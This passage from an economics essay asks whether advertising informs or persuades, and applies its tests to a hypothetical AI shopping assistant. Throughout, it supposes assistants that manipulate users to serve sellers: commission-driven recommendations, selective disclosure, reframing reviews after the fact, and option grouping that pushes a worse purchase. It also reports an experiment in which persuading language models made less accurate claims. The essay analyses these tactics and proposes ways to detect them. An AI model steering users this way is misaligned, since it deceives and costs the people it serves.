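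This result supports Becker and Murphy, since the opposite result would have counted against them. But it doesn't establish that tastes are fixed, because using a product might strengthen a taste for both the product and its advertisements. *The impact of advertising on consumer price sensitivity in experience goods markets* (Erdem, Keane and Sun, 2007) examines Becker and Murphy's suggestion that advertising usually makes demand more elastic by raising what marginal buyers will pay. Confirming this prediction would be even less decisive, because economists who hold the informative view also expect more elastic demand.

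### Would users pay for the portrait?

Becker and Murphy's definition suggests testing whether people would pay for an advertisement if it were sold separately. Quiggin thinks most advertising would fail this test, because viewers put up with television commercials in return for the programmes, and billboards take people's attention without giving them anything. Crooked Timber's *TANSTAAFL* (2015) contrasts ordinary advertisements with specialist magazines, which people buy because they contain useful information about products. This would not have troubled Becker much, since he preferred to say that programmes compensate viewers for the advertising, and thought consumers' behaviour was in some ways easier to explain if many advertisements made them worse off.

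The lack of a separate market for advertisements is still weak evidence. As Bagwell explains, a seller would find it hard to charge everyone who enjoyed a commercial, or to check that people who were paid to watch one actually watched it.

An assistant's developer could run the test more easily. The assistant could give the plain comparison and offer the portrait as an extra, for a few cents or another click. If hardly anyone accepted, the developer could not easily defend including the portrait in every answer by saying that users enjoy it. If many accepted, the result would be harder to interpret, because people also pay for information, and some pay to change their tastes, for example by taking a wine course. Users would also have to decide before reading the portrait, and someone it persuaded might be glad afterwards to have accepted. The developer would then again have to choose between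 that user's earlier and later tastes.

Suppose the portrait really adds $250 of enjoyment to the expensive machine. On the complementary view, the user gains $150, and it would be odd to criticize the assistant for providing a pleasure. But the assistant could have written about slow mornings with the $250 machine instead. If that had added the same $250 of enjoyment, the user's surplus would have been $500, compared with $400 from the expensive machine. So even when the enjoyment is real, an assistant that uses it to steer the user towards the expensive machine can leave the user $100 worse off.

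The kind of enjoyment matters too. Nikes are cool because other people have seen the advertisements. A private conversation can improve a user's self-image but does little for their reputation. Stigler and Becker point out that social distinction is scarce, so one person's gain generally comes at others' expense. If an assistant recommended the same mark of distinction to millions of users, much of the benefit would cancel out. If a user would stop enjoying the machine after learning that its maker had paid for the portrait, their enjoyment depended on a false belief about why the assistant recommended the machine.

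### Respecting choices, except suspect ones

Behavioural welfare economics is the study of how to judge people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2009) proposes a way to do this without first working out anyone's true tastes. It describes each choice by the options available and the "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation, such as the order of items on a list, that may affect the choice but that a planner acting for the person would not treat as relevant to their welfare. Roughly, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

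Suppose the user would pay $250 extra for the expensive machine after reading the comparison and $500 extra after reading the portrait. An economist who respects both choices concludes that the expensive machine is worth between $250 and $500 more to the user. It would be the better purchase if it cost $200 more and the worse one at $550 more, but at the actual difference of $350, the economist can't say which is better.

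Bernheim and Rangel narrow such ranges by discarding choices that people make when they misperceive their options. Suppose someone picks one option when both are described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the person may have been unable to read the text, so an economist has good reason to ignore the second choice. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of traffic because they looked the wrong way, and nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. Evidence of misperception could come from neuroscience, or from asking people what they thought they were choosing.

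To apply this to the portrait, an economist again has to decide whether it informed or persuaded the user. Bernheim and Rangel define the available options partly by the information a person has, so a message that informs the user changes the options, while one that only affects the choice is an ancillary condition. The portrait might even count as a feature of the machine if the user goes on enjoying the image at home. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if a planner chose for the user. A red car would still be red, but the circumstances in which the user would have chosen it would be gone. They accept that economists may draw the line between options and ancillary conditions in different places.

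Which choices are suspect depends on the same question. If the portrait gave the user a false belief, the economist should discard the choice that followed it. If the comparison corrected a misunderstanding, the economist should discard choices made before it. But if the user understood everything and came to value slow mornings more, neither the earlier nor the later choice is suspect. An economist could add persuasion to the conditions that make a choice suspect, but that would assume that persuasion makes a choice unreliable, which is the point in dispute. Bernheim and Rangel mention excluding situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", but the criterion they develop in detail covers only misperception.

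Asking the user which choice to respect doesn't settle the question. Their decision about whether to choose after the comparison or after the portrait is also a choice made under a particular condition, and Bernheim and Rangel see no reason to rank it above the others. Similarly, Bernheim objects to relying on regret because it arbitrarily favours the person's later point of view.

Bernheim's defence is that economists can check whether someone understood their options without knowing their true tastes. In one of his examples, Norma chooses a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and if she looked inside both boxes she would choose the red one, which contains apples. A factual question would have revealed her mistake, which has nothing to do with her taste in fruit. Bernheim argues that economic research has found many errors of this kind but has never shown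 that people want the wrong things for their own sake. He also doubts that people have complete "true preferences" in their heads. They weigh things up when they need to choose, and the weights may depend on the context. If so, there may be no fact about which of the user's two valuations was the real one, and the range from $250 to $500 is the most an economist can honestly report. Economists who disagree about a suspect condition can do the calculation both ways and see whether the result changes.

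This is a good defence when influence works through false beliefs. A developer could ask users whether the $600 machine makes better coffee, and give less weight to the choices of those who got it wrong. But if a user answers every question correctly and still wants the expensive machine, the developer has only a range and no verdict, and this is where the earlier-tastes and later-tastes standards disagree. The check also depends on asking the right questions. A user who had read only the truthful list of the machine's merits would answer correctly about the steel body, the heating time and the guarantee, and would go wrong only if asked what else was for sale.

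## Can true information serve the speaker and not the listener?

Even a user who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the assistant is trying to achieve can follow honest advice and end up no better off than with no advice. So although one could blame the user for not asking what was left out when the truthful list of the $600 machine's merits costs them an extra $350, better reasoning by the user would not always make honest advice useful.

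### Advice that is worth nothing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far one person can influence another by choosing what the other finds out. It uses "persuade" to mean changing beliefs in any way. Tastes stay fixed in the model, so all the influence in it is informative.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers work for an assistant that earns a commission on every sale. Suppose 30% of the products a user asks about suit them. A good purchase is worth +1 to the user and a bad one −1, so they buy if the chance that a product suits them is above 50%. At exactly 50% they are indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume they buy. Without advice, the chance is only 30%, so the user buys nothing.

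If the assistant revealed which products suit the user, it would sell 30 out of every 100. It can sell 60 by recommending the 30 that suit the user and 30 of the 70 that don't. A recommended product then has a 50% chance of suiting the user, which is enough for the user to buy it.

| What the assistant does | Purchases per 100 products | Good purchases | Bad purchases | User's average gain per product |
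|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals which products suit the user | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Recommends every suitable product and three sevenths of the rest | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The user knows the assistant's rule and draws the right conclusion each time. They start out thinking that a product has a 30% chance of suiting them, and end up at 50% if the assistant recommends it or zero if it doesn't. They are better informed, but at 50% buying is only as good as not buying, so they gain nothing by following the recommendation.

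If the user reasons correctly, the only limit on the assistant is that the user's beliefs must average out to the original 30%. Here they do, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. In general, if fewer than half of the products are suitable, the assistant can recommend twice as many as are suitable before the user stops listening. So a better catalogue doesn't necessarily help the user. If 45% of the products were suitable, the assistant would recommend 90%, and the user would still gain nothing.

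All 40 products that the assistant advises against are unsuitable, so its advice against products is perfectly reliable. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells some buyers that a car isn't for them, which makes the remaining buyers more willing to trust him. In their model, this frankness lets the firm "extract all the consumer surplus". An assistant that sometimes talks users out of a purchase may therefore still be working for the seller. A better check is how many of the products it recommends suit the people who buy them.

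Outside information may not help the user if the developer anticipates it. Suppose independent reviews expose half of the unsuitable products. If the assistant keeps its old rule, the user buys 45 products, 30 of them good, and gains 0.15 per product. But a developer who expected users to read the reviews could have the assistant recommend 60 of the 70 unsuitable products. The reviews would expose 30 of those, and the user would again buy 30 good products and 30 bad ones.

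All of this assumes that the user knows the rule and that the assistant sticks to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic in some settings, such as when the law makes a prosecutor hand over evidence or when a buyer tries a free version of some software. Developers do decide much of an assistant's behaviour in advance, but users rarely know what they decided. If a user took every recommendation to be honest, the assistant could recommend all 100 products and the user would lose 0.4 per product. A well-informed, careful user should therefore expect at least to break even on average, but a trusting user can lose.

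Telling users the rule, an obvious remedy, can backfire. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) studies a platform that decides which of two products a shopper sees first. The platform earns more on one product and knows which suits the shopper better. Some shoppers will look at the second product if it seems worthwhile, while others always buy the first. If shoppers don't know the rule, the platform does best by always putting the more profitable product first, so shoppers learn nothing from the order.

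If shoppers do know the rule, the platform can use the order to inform them. When the profitable product has a moderate chance of being the better match, first place becomes evidence that a product is a good match, and shoppers benefit. When that chance is low, the platform does better by making first place evidence of a poor match, which encourages shoppers to look further. Those who can't look further buy the first product anyway and are worse off than if the rule were secret. Boleslavsky and colleagues also find that the benefit in the moderate case disappears if the platform can make recommendations separately from the order, because it then always puts the profitable product first again.

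### Reading silence as bad news

Two older papers give a more hopeful answer. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but may say as little as they like. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, buyers can conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best by giving the number.

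*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman with many facts to report. The salesman can always report everything, so he would never make a report that leaves buyers with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so if their opinion is never too low, it is never too high either. The salesman therefore gains nothing by withholding facts. By this argument, a user who reads a list of the $600 machine's merits and finds nothing about the pump should assume that the pump is terrible.

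This argument doesn't apply to the assistant in the earlier example, because it never finds out which of its 60 recommended products are the good ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same even if the assistant is allowed to withhold its findings, as long as it can prove whatever it says and the user knows what it checked. Requiring the assistant to disclose everything it knows would therefore not be enough to protect the user, since a developer could build an assistant that doesn't look very closely. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that tobacco companies can similarly limit the precision of the health studies they commission.

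Full disclosure also doesn't guarantee that the buyer benefits. In Grossman's model, the seller is a monopolist and charges the most that the informed buyer would pay. If the buyer learns that a machine is worth $700 to them, they pay $700 for it.

The argument also depends on conditions that often won't hold for assistants. Buyers must be able to check easily what the seller says. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A buyer can easily check that the $600 machine has a five-year guarantee, but would find it harder to check that the machine is "well made".

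Buyers must also know what the seller has information about. As Milgrom points out, his proof in effect assumes they can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If an assistant might have no data on the pump, an assistant with bad news about it can stay silent and appear to have none.

Milgrom considers buyers with limited attention. If a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose there are forty facts about each machine and the user can absorb five. If two machines have the same five best features, the user isn't fooled on average but can't tell them apart, even if one is decent in every other respect and the other is awful.

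Choosing which facts to mention can also help the user. Someone in a small flat may be glad to hear about a machine's noise instead of its steel body. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) show in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* that firms and consumers can both benefit when firms use personal data to decide what to disclose. The result depends on how much firms compete, whether consumers are wary of the data collection, and whether firms can set a different price for each person.

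Even a very suspicious user may not know what to be suspicious of. In Grossman's model, the buyer already knows the best alternative to buying, but the coffee drinker did not. The coffee drinker spent $350 more than necessary because the $250 machine was never mentioned, and assuming the worst about the $600 machine's pump would not have revealed that the cheaper one existed.

Many people are not suspicious enough about what they aren't told. In a simple disclosure game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the missing information unless they received repeated feedback. Someone who buys a coffee machine every ten years gets almost no such feedback.

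### Facts in bulk

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on what happens when an assistant supplies facts for one side. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. "Persuasion" here means any shift in agreement, whether it came from new beliefs or new values.

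The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting agreement by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

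The more persuasive conversations tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model set up to be as persuasive as possible would shift agreement by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. In an average conversation, models made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive set-up would therefore give people more than three times as many accurate claims as an average conversation, and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

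The false claims were probably not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were also no more persuasive. If so, removing every false claim might leave most of the effect in place. The remaining effect would come largely from selective disclosure, since the models were choosing facts to support an assigned position.

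The evidence that the facts themselves persuade people is weaker. The researchers randomized the strategy, not the number of claims, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or better organized. Across strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The experiments also don't show how many participants would have kept their new opinions after hearing the best opposing facts.

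### Who chooses the categories?

An assistant can also influence how a user reads facts without hiding any of them. Suppose ten of the $600 machine's twenty reviews complain about the pump, but only one of the eight most recent does. The assistant shows the user all twenty but suggests counting only the recent ones, because manufacturers often fix early faults. The apparent risk falls from one in two to one in eight. If the recent reviews had been the bad ones, the assistant could have said that eight reviews are too few to mean much. Each suggestion is reasonable by itself, but the assistant picks between them after seeing which one favours the sale. This wouldn't work on the user in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, because they know how to interpret every piece of evidence before they see it.

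Questions can have a similar effect. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) model an assistant that narrows down a choice by asking the user to pick between groups of options. The user sees only how good each group is on average and chooses the better one.

Suppose five coffee machines would give the user surpluses of $250, $150, $100, $0 and $0. As before, the $250 surplus comes from the $250 machine and the $150 surplus from the $600 machine. The assistant asks, "Would you like the $600 machine, or one of the others?" Grouping the best machine with three worse ones brings the average surplus of the others down to $87.50, so the user takes the $600 machine and ends up $100 worse off than with the best one.

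Banchio and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows the user's tastes can lead them in this way to any option of at least average value, but never to one worse than average. They also show that, given what the assistant shows them, the user never has reason to regret an earlier answer, so asking users whether they are happy with their answers wouldn't reveal the problem. An assistant that doesn't know the user's tastes has much less power. With five options, it can guarantee at most a quarter of what a fully informed assistant could earn.

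The model assumes users accept the groups without thinking about why the assistant chose them. A user could defeat the trick by asking to see all five machines separately, but people may not bother, particularly when the questions seem helpful. Banchio, writing for Bocconi University, gives the example of an assistant that is asked for a restaurant and responds by asking whether the user prefers meat or fish. He argues that the assistant has by then already made the most important choice, which is what to ask and in what order.

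Research on assistants that ask questions partly supports this worry. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a coding assistant that asks programmers yes-or-no questions about design decisions. Some participants tended to answer "yes" without thinking critically, and the researchers warn that such an assistant may fail to ask the questions that matter most. In the *Is That Clear?* (2026) experiment, an assistant asked users about two of the three parts of a decision and filled in the third at random. A commercial assistant could instead fill it in with whatever earned the most money.

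### Supplying what was left out

A natural test is to tell the user what the assistant left out and see whether they would still make the same choice. The user who read the comparison of the two coffee machines probably would, while the user who read only the list of merits would probably change their mind on hearing about the $250 machine. Consumer law has a related test for omissions.

The test doesn't require knowing the user's true tastes or the assistant's intentions. It also fills a gap in Bernheim's proposal to check whether people understood their options, because it brings up facts the user would not have known to ask about. Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they told participants which books were sponsored and let them reconsider, but a full version of the test would also correct how the assistants undersold rival books.

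It is hard to decide which facts count as left out. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the assistant may have told the user everything it knows, so it would pass if only facts it knows count. If facts it could easily have found out also count, the user would learn which products suit them and would drop half of their purchases. The second version of the test is more useful, but the tester has to decide how much effort to expect from the assistant.

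The tester also can't tell the user everything, and can steer the second choice by deciding which facts to add. One solution is to have another assistant make the best truthful case for the strongest alternative. For political questions, Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes an outside standard called DeliberationBench, under which an assistant should influence someone's views in much the way a deliberative poll would. In these polls, randomly chosen citizens with differing views discuss an issue in a structured way. This standard makes it harder for a tester to bias the result, but deliberative polls aren't held on personal choices, such as which coffee machine to buy or whether to move to another city.

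People may also stick to a choice because they have already made it, or change it because any new information makes them think again. A developer could control for both effects by comparing users who hear the missing facts afterwards with users who hear everything from the start and users who hear only irrelevant extra facts.

The test doesn't work when no information is missing, as with the twenty reviews. In that case, the developer would have to keep the facts the same and change how the assistant presents them. *CAVEAT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that shop for users, does this by giving the agents the same products and prices with and without eight steering mechanisms. Any difference then comes from the order, prominence and timing of true information. Developers could run the same comparison with human users.

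A user can also pass the test after persuasive influence. If the portrait changed the user's tastes, they might hear all about the $250 machine and still buy the expensive one.

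## Can people's choices show whether they were informed or persuaded?

A single sale of the $600 machine can't show whether the portrait changed the user's beliefs or tastes, but a pattern across many users may show more. For example, facts should make little difference to people who already know them, while an appealing image might still affect their choice. Economists have based several tests on differences like this, and a developer could run a version of each on an assistant's users.

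### The experience test

People who have eaten a yogurt know how it tastes, so an advertisement can't tell them much about it. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, argued that the information in an advertisement should therefore mainly affect people who have never tried the brand, whereas the prestige or image it conveys should affect everyone.

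Ackerberg tested this on Yoplait 150, a recently launched yogurt. Adamopoulos's slides on the paper describe data on 2,000 households in two markets from 1986 to 1988, covering weekly prices, purchases and the television advertisements that reached each household. Bagwell reports that the advertisements clearly increased purchases by households that had never bought the yogurt. Their effect on households that had bought it was small, could have been zero, and weakened as the number of earlier purchases rose. Ackerberg concluded that the advertisements mainly informed people.

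Suppose an assistant mentions a new brand of coffee beans to a random half of its users. Among users who have never tried the beans, 12% of those who hear about them buy a bag, compared with 4% of the rest. Among users who have tried them, the figures are 31% and 30%. If the mention's effect on the brand's image raises purchases equally in both groups, it accounts for one point of the eight-point increase among users who have never tried the beans, and information accounts for the other seven.

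In *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets*, Ackerberg (2003) reached the same conclusion with a fuller model of how shoppers learn. In it, households first guess how much they will like the yogurt, then revise that guess as they eat it. Advertising can change the guess, either directly or because households take heavy advertising as a sign of quality, as Nelson suggested. It can also make them enjoy the yogurt more. Ackerberg used the estimates to calculate what the information was worth to shoppers and how they would fare under different rules on advertising.

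The test relies heavily on the assumption that image affects experienced and inexperienced people equally. A portrait might make someone want to be the kind of person who takes mornings slowly, and once they have bought the beans they may need no further convincing. Later advertisements would then have no effect on them, and the test would count the sale as an effect of information, even though a change in tastes caused it. Even when the test finds an effect on experienced buyers, it doesn't show whether the image changed their tastes or gave them something extra to enjoy, because Ackerberg's prestige effect covers both.

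Reminders cause a different problem, because their effect on choices can look the same as that of persuasion. Bagwell describes a study of ketchup and detergent in which advertising hardly affected people who had just bought a brand but attracted people who had not bought it recently. Many of those people presumably knew what the ketchup tasted like. The advertising may have reminded them that the brand existed, which is a kind of information, or made it more attractive.

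Experienced buyers also differ from new ones in ways unrelated to knowledge. They may buy out of habit, or ignore an advertisement because they have already stocked up. *Learning Models*, a survey of two decades of this research, lists separating learning from habit and stockpiling as one of the main challenges. Yogurt also carries little prestige, so the result may not apply to products such as watches or trainers. Bagwell objects more generally that studies of this kind cover a narrow set of goods and assume that no unobserved factor influences both people's choices and the prices and advertising they see.

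A developer could avoid part of that last problem, because an assistant can randomly choose which users to mention a product to. With beans or a subscription, the developer would then compare new and existing customers. Coffee machines are harder, since owners won't need another for years, but the developer could show the portrait to some owners of the $600 machine and ask all the owners how much they would accept to give it up. If the portrait raised the owners' price by about as much as it raised what other users would pay, it probably influenced people through something other than facts about the machine. This test requires owners who know the machine well, and someone who has had it for a week may still be learning about it.

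### The expertise test

Pharmacists know what is in a headache pill. If they choose differently from other shoppers who want the same things from a pill, the other shoppers are probably making mistakes. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) used this idea to investigate why people pay extra for national brands. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 of its own-brand tablets, which had the same dosage and active ingredient.

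A shopper chooses Bayer if they think it is worth at least $4.30 more. Suppose someone thinks it is worth $5 more but would put the difference at $1 if they knew what a pharmacist knows. That knowledge would lead them to switch, and their gain would be

price difference − true difference in worth = $4.30 − $1 = $3.30.

The true difference doesn't have to be zero. Bronnenberg and colleagues allow that Bayer might be more reliable, or that a familiar name might be comforting. They count both as real benefits and use the experts' choices to find out how large such benefits are.

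"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" combined records of what American households bought between 2004 and 2011 with surveys of the shoppers' jobs and knowledge. Pharmacists chose national brands of headache remedy 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer. For salt, sugar and baking soda, store brands made up 77% of chefs' purchases, compared with 60% for the average consumer. The gap between chefs and demographically similar people was 12 percentage points.

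Several results suggest that pharmacists choose differently because of what they know, and not simply because they are a different sort of person. Registered nurses knew far more about headache remedies than lawyers did, although lawyers have more schooling and higher pay. Health workers other than pharmacists and doctors were more likely than similar shoppers to buy store-brand headache remedies but no more likely to buy store-brand salt or sugar, so they weren't just thriftier. The most convincing result is that having a health job made little further difference among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and thought store brands just as safe, which suggests that the job mattered mainly through what people knew.

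Expertise mattered much less for most food and drink. Across 50 health categories, being a pharmacist or doctor reduced the chance of buying the national brand by about a quarter on average. Across 241 food and drink categories, being a chef reduced it by 2%, and in 93 of them chefs leaned towards the national brand. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone knew as much as a pharmacist or doctor, and prices stayed the same, consumer surplus from headache remedies would rise by 4% of what people spend on them, and the national brands would lose half their profits. In most food and drink categories, the changes would be under 1%.

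The expertise test detects false beliefs, so it doesn't show that advertising for food brands is harmless or that it works by informing people. When experts also pay extra for a brand, the product may be better, they may enjoy its image, or advertising may have shaped their tastes along with everyone else's. For example, a chef may have grown up with the same soft-drink commercials as the customers.

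The test also assumes that experts and other people would want the same things if they knew the same facts. Bronnenberg and colleagues add that pharmacists know which facts are relevant and how to make a good decision about medicine, so giving a shopper a list of active ingredients may not have the same effect as a pharmacist's training. They also point out that believing in a branded aspirin may make it work better. If so, correcting the belief could lead the shopper to buy a cheaper pill but get less relief from it.

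Shoppers can sometimes learn to judge a product for themselves by trying it. *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders, 2018) reports blind tastings in a chain of supermarkets near Chicago that compared the chain's own biscuits, Greek yogurt and ice cream with the leading brands. Before tasting, 81% of participants said the store brand was at least as good, but only 44% expected to prefer it. After tasting, 73% preferred it.

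In the following week, the store brand's share of the participants' purchases in these categories rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 8%. The increase fell to 8 points over the rest of the first month and 2 points over the months after that. Because the participants had volunteered, the researchers compared their purchases with those of other people who had shopped in the same stores on the same days. The researchers think the participants gradually forgot what they had learned. A developer who sees an assistant's influence fade therefore can't conclude that it was persuasive, since the effect of information can fade too.

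To run the expertise test on an assistant, a developer could ask coffee machine repairers and ordinary users to choose a machine, with or without the portrait. If the portrait moved ordinary users away from the repairers' choices but didn't change what the repairers chose, it probably gave users a false belief. If it moved both groups equally, it more likely changed tastes or added a pleasure. The plain comparison should bring ordinary users' choices closer to the repairers'. But repairers may also like machines they can take apart, which is a taste rather than knowledge, so the developer would have to check that the two groups wanted similar things from a machine. A blind tasting of coffee from both machines would avoid that problem, but the developer would learn nothing about the pump from it.

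### The comparison test

If advertising informs people about alternatives, they should become more sensitive to price, and sellers should charge less. Benham (1972), in *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses*, looked for these effects by comparing American states with different advertising laws. Kobayashi and Muris (2016), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, describe the study as an early and very influential use of differences in state law as a natural experiment.

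In a 1963 national survey, people paid an average of $33.04 for eyeglasses in states that banned all eyeglass advertising and $26.34 in states with no restrictions. After adjusting for income, age, sex and family size, Benham estimated the difference at $7.48. Tremblay and Tremblay quote averages that are further apart, which come from 21 buyers in North Carolina and 27 in Texas and the District of Columbia. Benham warned that this comparison probably overstates the effect, because North Carolina had other laws that tended to raise prices.

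Banning only price advertising seemed to raise prices less than banning all advertising. Buyers in states with the narrower ban paid about $1.32 more than buyers in unrestricted states, while buyers under a full ban paid $7.37 more. So advertisements that don't mention prices may still lower them, perhaps because large, cheap sellers need some way to attract customers from a wide area. Representatives of several chains told Benham that they wouldn't enter a market where they couldn't advertise. This is the least secure of the findings, because without the buyers from New York, the two kinds of ban would have appeared to raise prices by about the same amount.

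Benham had no data on the quality of the glasses, though three companies made about 90% of those worn in the United States. A more serious problem is that opticians who are organized enough to win a ban on advertising may also be organized enough to keep prices high in other ways. Benham tried to account for this, for instance by including the number of optometrists and opticians per person, but suggested that tracking prices when a law changed would be a better test.

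Glazer (1981), in *Advertising, information, and prices*, studied a drop in advertising that grocers' lobbying did not cause. In 1978, a newspaper strike stopped supermarkets in Queens, New York, from advertising in the usual way, while supermarkets on Long Island kept advertising. Prices of commonly advertised foods rose in Queens relative to Long Island during the strike and fell back when it ended. Milyo and Waldfogel (1999), in *The Effect of Price Advertising on Prices*, point out two limits. Glazer looked only at meat, fruit and vegetables that stores often advertised, and found no effect on prices at smaller stores that didn't normally advertise.

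The economists Milyo and Waldfogel studied a wider range of products. Rhode Island had banned liquor stores from advertising prices since 1956. In 1995, Milyo and Waldfogel learned that the Supreme Court would hear a challenge to the ban, and they began collecting prices before the ruling. The Court struck down the ban in May 1996. By June 1997, the economists had 6,480 prices for 33 products at 115 stores in Rhode Island and Massachusetts, where such advertising had been legal all along.

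| Prices in Rhode Island after the ban | Change relative to Massachusetts | Prices observed |
|---|---|---|
| At stores that did not advertise in the newspaper | Under 1%, not clearly different from zero | 1,328 |
| Products that an advertising store was not advertising | Under 1%, not clearly different from zero | 124 |
| Products that a store was advertising | Down about 20% | 22 |

This fits Stigler's theory poorly. If advertising makes prices easier to compare, they should fall generally and differ less between stores, but Milyo and Waldfogel found that the overall average didn't clearly fall and the differences didn't narrow. Stores that advertised cut prices on products their rivals were advertising, while the other stores didn't respond, perhaps because their customers weren't comparing prices. The 20% figure also comes from very few observations, though it is similar in size to Glazer's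 result.

Advertising may still have informed people without changing most stores' prices. The stores that later advertised in the newspaper were already almost 8% cheaper than stores that never advertised. Sales of lottery tickets, which the researchers used as a rough measure of customer numbers, suggest that these stores gained customers once they advertised. If one store charges $10 for a bottle, another charges $9.20, and each has half the customers, the average price paid is $9.60. If half of the more expensive store's customers then move to the cheaper one, the average falls to $9.40, although neither store has changed its price. Someone studying an assistant should therefore look at what its users pay, not only at what stores charge.

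Sellers may also cut only the prices that people will compare. *The influence of media attention on retail price competition* (Clark, Foros and Kind, 2025) studies retailers who lower prices to win media comparisons. If millions of people asked assistants for the cheapest coffee machine, sellers could similarly cut the price of the machines and recoup the money on filters.

Researchers can measure price sensitivity more directly, but the results differ between products. Bagwell describes an experiment in which researchers increased the advertising for a frequently purchased brand to families on one television cable and left it unchanged for families on another. Demand became less sensitive to price among the families who saw more advertising. In a study of aluminium foil and dry dog food, more exposure to advertising was associated with greater sensitivity to price.

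Neither result settles how the advertising worked. Facts can make people less sensitive to price, as when a user learns that the $250 machine won't fit under their kitchen cupboards and buys the other one even if its price goes up. Image advertising can also make demand more sensitive to price, as Becker and Murphy expected. A change in price sensitivity is useful evidence about whether sellers can charge more, but weaker evidence about what changed in the buyer's mind.

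To run this test on an assistant, the developer could show both machines to everyone who has read either the comparison or the portrait, and give a random half $50 off the one the assistant didn't favour. If the discount leads 20 in 100 users who read the comparison to choose that machine, but only 5 in 100 who read the portrait, the portrait has made users less responsive to an alternative. Everyone needs to see both machines because users who had read only the list of the $600 machine's merits would otherwise learn from the discount that the $250 machine existed, and the developer would mistake the effect of that news for sensitivity to price. The developer would also have to account for how many users favoured each machine to begin with, because nearly undecided people are the easiest to sway.

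### The content test

Changing one part of a message while leaving the rest alone can show whether that part affects people. *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment of this kind. A South African lender mailed loan offers to former clients and randomly varied the interest rate, the deadline and several features of the letter, such as the photograph and the number of example loans.

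Including a photograph of an attractive woman, showing fewer example loans, and not suggesting a use for the money each increased demand by about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter. These effects are unlikely to come from better knowledge of the offer, because a photograph contains no information about the terms of a loan and fewer examples means less information. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that the letters appealed to intuition more than to reason. They also found it difficult to predict which features would matter, which is a reason to doubt that a list of forbidden phrases would make an assistant safe.

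But the photograph may not have changed what anyone wanted. It could have caught the attention of people who would otherwise have thrown the letter away, but who then read the terms and found that the loan suited them. Or it could have made recipients trust the lender more than they should. The experiment shows how much a feature affected demand, but not whether it did so through beliefs or tastes.

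Research on car insurance shows why the wording of a message can't settle whether it informed or persuaded people. In *Informational and Noninformational Advertising Content*, Tsai and Honka (2021) combined data on television advertisements from 2010 to 2016 with records of which insurers people knew about, considered and bought from. According to UCLA Anderson Review, which reported on an earlier version of the work, 10% of the advertisements emphasized prices and policy features, 30% relied on the brand name and humour, and the rest mixed the two.

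In that earlier version, *Non-Informational Advertising Informing Consumers* (2018), Tsai and Honka found that brand names and jokes in advertisements made people more aware of an insurer, but facts about policies did not. They think this content made the brand easier to remember. Someone who learns that an insurer exists from a talking gecko in an advertisement with almost no facts has still gained a true and possibly useful belief. But people may also favour an insurer merely because its name comes to mind first. And because insurers didn't choose the content of their advertisements at random, this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the loan letters.

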